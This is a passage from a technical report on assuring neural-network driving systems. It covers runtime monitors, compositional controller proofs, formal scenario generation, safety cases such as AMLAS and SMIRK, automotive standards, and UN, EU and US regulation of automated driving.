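The monitor also doesn't check whether the classifier recognises every right-hand bend. If it misses a bend, the proof doesn't cover that image. Cheng and colleagues express this risk as a share of all images, which can make it look small. If 5% of images show right-hand bends and the classifier misses a fifth of them, only 1% of all images are left uncovered. The approach failed completely for some properties. A classifier for vehicles in the next lane did no better than chance, probably because the last layers no longer contain that information.

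The monitor also needs testing. If it raises a false alarm on one image in 10,000, and the camera records 30 images a second, there will be a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. If engineers widen the monitor's limits to avoid this, the proof may no longer hold. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) emphasise that developers need data from outside the operational design domain to design monitors rigorously.

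The car also needs a safe fallback after an alarm. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) developed a logic for proving that a fallback is safe even if the main controller is a black box, and tried it on a car that has to pull over. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) connects such proofs with simulation. It proves that every controller that respects certain limits avoids collisions, then generates monitors that check whether the car's commands and motion match the proof. In simulation, the same monitors measure how close a test comes to those limits, and testers can use this score to guide their search.

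### Contracts between cruise control and lane keeping

A perception contract separates the network from the rest of the vehicle. Engineers can use similar contracts to separate one driving function from another. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, present a framework called CoCoSaFe and apply it to cruise control and lane keeping. The two functions affect each other, because no steering system can keep a car in a sharp bend if it enters too fast. The contract therefore limits the speed *v* to

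v ≤ √(gμ/κ),

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, μ the friction between tyres and road, and κ the curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. With μ = 0.8, the limit in a bend with a radius of 50 metres is about 20 metres per second. Cruise control may assume that the curvature stays within set bounds, and lane keeping may assume the same about the speed.

For each function, the team computed a safe set of states, which plays the same role as the invariant for cruise control. The verifier therefore only has to check that the controller's command never takes the car out of the set in a single time step.

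CoCoSaFe checks the code that would run in the car, not just a formula for the controller. It proved two of seven controllers safe. Both plan several steps ahead using the same equations as the proof. It found counterexamples for the other five, including a cruise-control network with only 151 parameters that didn't brake hard enough when the car ahead slowed sharply.

The code checker alone timed out on this network after an hour, so the team split the task into three parts. They ran the real network from two individual states, checked the surrounding code with a three-neuron network in place of the real one, and checked the real network with the verifier Marabou. This took about 21 minutes, including one minute for Marabou. Most network proofs leave out the code that loads and runs the network, although a bug there could make the car unsafe.

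The two successful proofs assume perfect perception and simple equations of motion. Nenchev and colleagues also ran the controllers in an in-house vehicle simulator and report that repairs made many of the controllers safer, but they give no figures. They suggest turning counterexamples into test scenarios and using the safe sets as runtime monitors.

### Scenarios from a model checker

VIVAS, a framework from a project funded by the European Space Agency, uses formal methods to choose simulations. In *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and colleagues (2023) applied it to a three-lane highway. They wrote a simplified model of the tested car and two others, and described each traffic situation by the positions of the other cars on a three-by-three grid around the tested car.

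To produce a test, a model checker tries to prove that a certain sequence of situations can never occur, for example that two other cars are first ahead of the tested car and later on either side of it. If the sequence is possible, the model checker returns a counterexample, which lists the movements that lead to it. A program then translates these movements into a scenario for CARLA. With Scenic and VerifAI, by contrast, a person must write the scenario before the tools vary its details.

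Of 4,096 possible sequences, the team selected 144, and the model checker found movements for all of them. They then simulated each from three starting positions with InterFuser, a driving system that uses neural networks, three cameras and a lidar:

| Starting position of the other cars | Runs that reproduced the sequence | Runs in which InterFuser hit a car ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m ahead | 68 of 144 | 3 | 2 |
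| Level | 73 of 144 | 17 | 4 |
| 3.5 m behind | 45 of 144 | 54 | 19 |

Fewer than half of the runs reproduced the intended sequence, because the simplified model was too different from the simulator. For example, its cars could accelerate at no more than 5.6 metres per second squared, while some cars in CARLA reached 12. As a result, the tests covered only 81 of the 144 sequences in simulation, although they covered all of them in the model. InterFuser crashed more often in runs that didn't reproduce the intended sequence (20%) than in those that did (13%).

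The crashes are still useful. In one, InterFuser kept the throttle open and the brakes off for more than two seconds, then drove into a car ahead that was slowly leaving the lane. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the perception system misjudged the other car's position. VIVAS proved that the sequences are possible in the simplified model, but it proved nothing about InterFuser or its networks.

### A parking system that learns from its alarms

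The European project FOCETA connected requirements, simulation and monitoring in one toolchain. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes its use for a car that parks itself at up to 2.8 metres per second. The main requirement is that the moving car never hits a pedestrian. The team used this to derive requirements for individual parts. For instance, the object detector has to locate pedestrians within a certain distance and error, and the emergency brake has to slow the car by at least 7 metres per second squared. That stops the car from full speed in 0.56 metres, not counting reaction time.

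A search tool then looks for dangerous variations of a scenario in which one pedestrian steps out from behind another. Separately, a monitor compares the detector's output with another program's estimate of depth and motion. When the team put an animal in the simulated car park, the detector usually missed it because the training images contained no animals. The monitor reported a higher risk, and another component stopped the car. The developers can then add images of animals and retrain the detector.

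Esen and Liao write that they formally verify the detector. Their method scores individual predictions by how much of the real object the predicted box covers and by a ratio of distances, but it doesn't prove anything over a set of inputs. They also trained the detector to improve this score, which reduced unsafe predictions while the number of accurate ones stayed about the same. The evidence for the whole parking system comes from simulation.

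### A workflow for one lane-keeping function

Such combinations are probably still rare in industry. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 34 people answered a survey question about methods for checking autonomous functions. Simulation-based testing was the most common method, at 20%, and automated model analysis the least common, at 3%. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that engineers prove what they can specify, test the assumptions behind the proofs, and limit the network's authority when an assumption fails.

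Lane keeping is one example of how this could work. The car described earlier corrects its sideways position twice a second and has 0.668 metres of room on each side. Its next offset is y′ = y − 0.5ŷ + w, where *y* is its present offset to the left, ŷ is the network's estimate of *y*, and *w* is the effect of the wind, at most 0.1 metres either way.

1. **Derive the limits.** The engineers calculate which estimates are safe at each position. When the car is 0.6 metres left of centre, ŷ must lie between 0.07 and 2.33 metres. The network may be badly wrong about the distance, but it must not place the car in the centre or to the right of it. These limits go to the simulation team.

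2. **Test the limits without the network.** The simulator runs the rest of the driving stack with estimates at the ends of the permitted ranges. If the car leaves its lane, the equation is too simple, perhaps because the steering reacts late. Raising *w* to 0.15 metres to allow for this would raise the smallest permitted estimate from 0.07 to 0.17. Suppose the original limits hold. The team passes them on, together with the positions at which the car has the least room for error.

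3. **Verify the network at those positions.** The engineers render clear and foggy images from each position, and a verifier checks the estimates for every blend. Suppose that, for the car 0.6 metres left of centre, it proves the property for all strengths except those between 0.4 and 0.5. At 0.45 it finds an estimate of −0.1, which places the car slightly to the right of centre. The counterexample and the unproved range go back to the simulation team.

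4. **Simulate the counterexample.** The car's next offset is 0.65 + w, so it stays in its lane in still air but leaves it in a gust that pushes it more than 2 centimetres to the left. The team repeats the drive with the simulator's own fog of similar strength, because the blend may be unrealistic. If the error persists, they add such images to the training data. The retrained network has to go through step 3 again, but the limits from steps 1 and 2 remain valid because they don't depend on the network.

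5. **Monitor what remains unproved.** The engineers list the assumptions behind the proofs, such as the limit on wind and the range of images. The monitor has to check each estimate before the car acts on it. In the example, a single wrong estimate can take the car from 0.6 to 0.75 metres off centre, so an alarm half a second later would come too late. Simulated drives with deliberate faults then show whether the monitor reacts in time and whether the fallback keeps the car in its lane.

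6. **Compare the assumptions with real drives.** Test drivers record the car's position, the network's estimates and the monitor's alarms. If gusts move the real car by 0.15 metres instead of 0.1, the engineers have to return to step 1 and calculate stricter limits, and some of the proofs from step 3 may fail under them.

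## What do standards, regulators and developers ask of each kind of evidence?

A developer with network proofs, simulated drives and track tests must still convince others that the vehicle is safe, usually with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument begins with a claim about the whole vehicle and divides it into narrower claims until a test result or proof can support each one.

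### From a claim about the vehicle to evidence about a network

AMLAS covers the part of the safety case that concerns machine learning. It takes the safety requirements for the whole system as its starting point, so developers first have to derive these from an analysis of hazards. For a car that has to stop for pedestrians at a crossing, the argument could run as follows:

1. **Vehicle:** the car does not hit pedestrians at the crossing.
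2. **Component:** when the car is 50 metres away, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct positions.
3. **Network:** every box the network draws is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.
4. **Evidence:** test results, a proof, or both.

The 50 metres and the 10% come from examples by Hawkins and colleagues. Each step needs its own justification. A box that is 10% too large may be harmless at 50 metres, but someone has to show that the planner can tolerate the error. AMLAS also assumes that the system requirements are correct. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify them, so a complete AMLAS argument supports only one branch of that safety case.

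AMLAS uses "shall" for required elements, and its notes and examples are only explanatory. Developers must carry out at least one verification activity for every network requirement. This can be testing, formal verification or both, so a developer can follow AMLAS without a formal proof. Local robustness appears only as an example of formal evidence, in which the developer reports which samples it verified and the size of the region around each one.

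A developer who chooses a proof has the extra task of justifying why the formal property is a good enough translation of the safety requirement. The safety case must also argue that the mathematical model in the proof matches the trained network, and that the assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings hold. AMLAS lists these claims but does not explain how to support them. For the lane-keeping network, the safety case would have to address the difference between the verifier's real-number arithmetic and the rounded arithmetic on the car's computer.

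Hawkins and colleagues are sceptical about proofs around single images. They write that knowing a network is robust to pixel changes below 0.06 gives a user little idea of how it will perform in rain. They consider such a result meaningful only if the developer translates the pixel range into something like a steering angle. By this criterion, a table of pixel certificates is weak evidence. The steering tolerance that Ghalan and colleagues derived from lane width is much closer to what AMLAS requires, although their average over many positions would need separate justification.

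Verification must also be sufficiently independent of development. For tests, this means hiding the verification data from the developers. The same precaution makes sense for proofs about recorded images, because developers who know which images the verifier will use could keep retraining the network until the proofs succeed for those images.

### A pedestrian-braking system from hazard to test

Complete safety cases for driving networks are rarely public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. SMIRK works on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network compares that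 part of the image with the training data and rejects the detection if the difference is too large. If the detection passes this anomaly check and a few plausibility rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The team identified two hazards, either of which could be fatal. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver can still brake, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the driver can do almost nothing about. The top requirement is therefore that SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From this the team derived numerical limits for the detector and tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The pedestrians and objects in these images were absent from the training data, and engineers who had not developed the network ran the tests.

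| Measure | Limit in the requirements | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

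The detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding an anomaly check reduced them from 330 to 23 but increased the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972.

The last row contradicts Borg and colleagues' conclusion that the component meets all its requirements. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the table of test results uses a limit of 3%. With the anomaly check, the component meets only the looser limit. An assessor comparing the evidence with the original requirement would have to ask which figure is right, and why.

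The detector's errors also do not correspond exactly to the hazards. The team counts a detection as false if the predicted box and the correct one have an intersection over union below 0.5. A badly drawn box around a real pedestrian therefore counts as a false detection, even though braking for that pedestrian is the right response.

For the system tests, the team divided the distances, speeds, directions and types of pedestrian into classes, which gave 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 scenarios that together include every pair of classes, and added 13 with objects such as cones and cubes. They then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for an object, and it braked in all 25 of the original pedestrian scenarios.

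The car still hit the pedestrian in two of these runs. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car only slowed from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. If it had braked at once and as strongly as in the first collision, at 3.7 metres per second squared or more, it would have slowed to below 12 metres per second. The recorded delay between the radar's warning and the brake command is zero, so the warning may have come late, or the brakes may have responded slowly. A test of the detector on separate images could not reveal either problem. Both runs count as passed because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid every collision.

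The safety case contains no proof about the network. Borg and colleagues relied on testing because it is more mature for such networks. Their detector has about 7.5 million parameters and takes colour images with about 1.1 million values, over 130 times as many as the input to the reduced YOLO in the verifier competition. Even if a verifier could handle the detector, proving that small pixel changes never remove a detection would do little to show that it meets the requirements about a pedestrian's pose, size and appearance.

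Completing the argument for even this very simple system required 34 documents and data sets. The team also reports that companies were highly reluctant to put their names on anything that might suggest liability, which may help explain why so few complete cases are public.

### Requirements and recommendations in the standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. A company that claims to follow one has to meet its requirements, but usually has more freedom with its recommended methods. The following five documents are the most relevant to a driving network:

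| Document | Subject | What the developer has to provide | Role of a network proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics and software | Safety requirements graded by risk, evidence that the design meets them, and a safety case | Not required |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken | Evidence that the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable | Optional evidence |
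| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI, suitable data, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient | Optional evidence |
| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | The whole autonomous vehicle | A safety case that covers a long list of topics, with an independent assessment | Optional evidence |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Formal methods for neural-network robustness, in any industry | For those who use such methods, a suitable property, input set and method | The subject of the document |

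ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people can control it. Its recommendations become stricter from A to D. For software units, it recommends formal verification at grades C and D, a weaker rating than the "highly recommended" it gives some other methods. This recommendation was written with conventional code in mind. As Ghalan and colleagues point out, the standard assigns requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list, and it needs adapting to accommodate machine learning.

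A network that steers a car out of its lane in fog may have no fault in this sense, because the computer runs exactly the network the developers trained. ISO 21448 covers such cases. Borg and colleagues describe its process as verification, which checks that the system meets its requirements in known hazardous scenarios, and validation, which searches for unknown hazardous scenarios and estimates how likely they are. A proof covering every strength of fog could support verification, but it cannot reveal hazards outside its input set, such as a reflection on a wet road, so validation still depends on simulation and driving.

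UL 4600 grades its entries from mandatory to recommended, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance and prescribes no particular test method, so developers have to argue that their own mix of evidence is good enough. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is more specific about proofs. It covers how to choose and apply formal methods to check properties such as stability, which is much like local robustness. It does not specify which products need a proof or how large the input set must be for a car.

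### The United Nations rules are not yet in force

In June 2026, the UN forum adopted its rules as two documents with different legal effects. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU members and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to make it law.

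The UN Regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of the notification dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

Both documents apply to systems that perform the entire driving task within their operational design domain. The manufacturer must use a safety case and an audited safety management system to show that the driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. At a March 2026 meeting recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on these two requirements and on monitoring after release than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

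Inside Global Tech does not list formal verification of networks among the expected means of validation. A manufacturer could presumably include a network proof in its safety case, but the manufacturer would still need simulations, track tests and road tests.

The UN rules also require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reports. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document what each simulation toolchain covers and its limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission explained in April that assessors may run their own confirmatory tests virtually, within the toolchain's scope and capability. A manufacturer then could not use a simulator validated only on dry roads to show that its car can brake in the rain.

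Regulators have not settled how far simulation can replace physical tests. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones left open questions about credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins. A UN reference document on AI is due in June 2027.

### The European Union and the United States

The EU already has binding rules for approving automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. An amendment that entered into force on 24 March 2026 added technical requirements and a validation process for cars that park themselves, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for Automated Valet Parking*.

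The EU rules combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept with physical tests, and they allow simulation if the manufacturer can show its toolchain is credible. Assessors consider what the simulator can represent, how closely its results match real measurements, whether its code and data are correct, whether staff can use it properly, and whether it suits the intended purpose. The rules do not require a proof of the network. A separate UN regulation covers systems that a human driver has to supervise, which would include many lane-keeping functions. According to the United Nations, it also has an annex on the credibility of simulation.

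In May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule in force specifically for automated driving, and therefore none that required a network proof or a validated simulator. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and lights. A robotaxi with ordinary controls can meet these standards without any federal assessment of how well it drives.

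A vehicle that does not meet federal motor vehicle safety standards, for example because it has no steering wheel, may need an exemption. According to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), a manufacturer can sell up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year for two or three years. It has to show that they are as safe as compliant vehicles and that the exemption is in the public interest. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is also adapting several standards to automated vehicles without manual controls. These changes would remove obstacles to selling such vehicles but would not test their driving.

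That may change. In January, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on the draft UN template, partly to help decide how the template might relate to future domestic rules. According to an agenda entry quoted by Sidley, the agency plans to ask how to assess the safety of automated vehicles and to identify driving skills that will need assessment.

### What developers publish

Several developers have published safety-case frameworks. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, released one in 2021 whose five main claims are that its vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. In 2025 it announced that it had completed the safety case for its first driverless lorry route in Texas. Waymo, which operates robotaxis, described its approach to safety cases in 2023. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation to see whether its system would have avoided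 them, and it compares its crash rates on public roads with those of human drivers. The crash-rate comparisons cover the whole vehicle in real traffic, but they require many miles of driving.

Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving networks, has published work on learned simulators. Its 2023 world model, GAIA-1, generates driving video from recorded video, text and driving actions.

Mobileye and NVIDIA have published mathematical arguments about planning. Mobileye's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), appeared in 2017. For a car that follows another at speed *v*, it requires a distance of at least

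d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here ρ is the response time, *a* is the car's maximum acceleration during that time, *b* is the minimum braking it then applies, *w* is the speed of the car ahead and B is that car's maximum braking. This is the stopping condition from the highway proof with an allowance for the response time. In the earlier example, with both cars at 30 metres per second, b = 5 and B = 8, setting ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2 raises the required distance from about 34 to 55 metres. If the car always responds as required when the distance becomes too short, it will not run into the car ahead, as long as that car brakes no harder than assumed. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, from 2019, works on a similar principle. It calculates the space each road user would need for a safety manoeuvre such as hard braking, and prevents the car from taking actions that would make these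 spaces overlap.

Like the cruise-control proofs, both arguments assume that the car measures the positions and speeds of other road users correctly, so they do not cover its perception networks. If the camera network reports a gap of 55 metres when the real gap is 45, a planner that follows RSS perfectly will treat an unsafe distance as safe.

Research on traffic rules also treats planning and perception separately. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys work that translated rules such as keeping a safe distance into formal logic and checked proofs about them by computer. For perception, it describes approximate methods that check whether small input changes affect the result. A company that calls its driving "formally verified" should therefore specify whether it means the rules, the code that applies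 them, or the network that supplies the measurements.

Mobileye deals with perception errors mainly through redundancy. It develops one system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. Suppose each misses a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours. If the misses are independent, both systems miss an object in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. In that case, the company can test each system separately in far less time than it would need to observe a joint failure. But if 1% of the camera system's misses occur in conditions that also blind the other system, such as heavy snow, joint failures happen about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. The developer therefore needs evidence that the two systems rarely fail together, which separate tests cannot provide.
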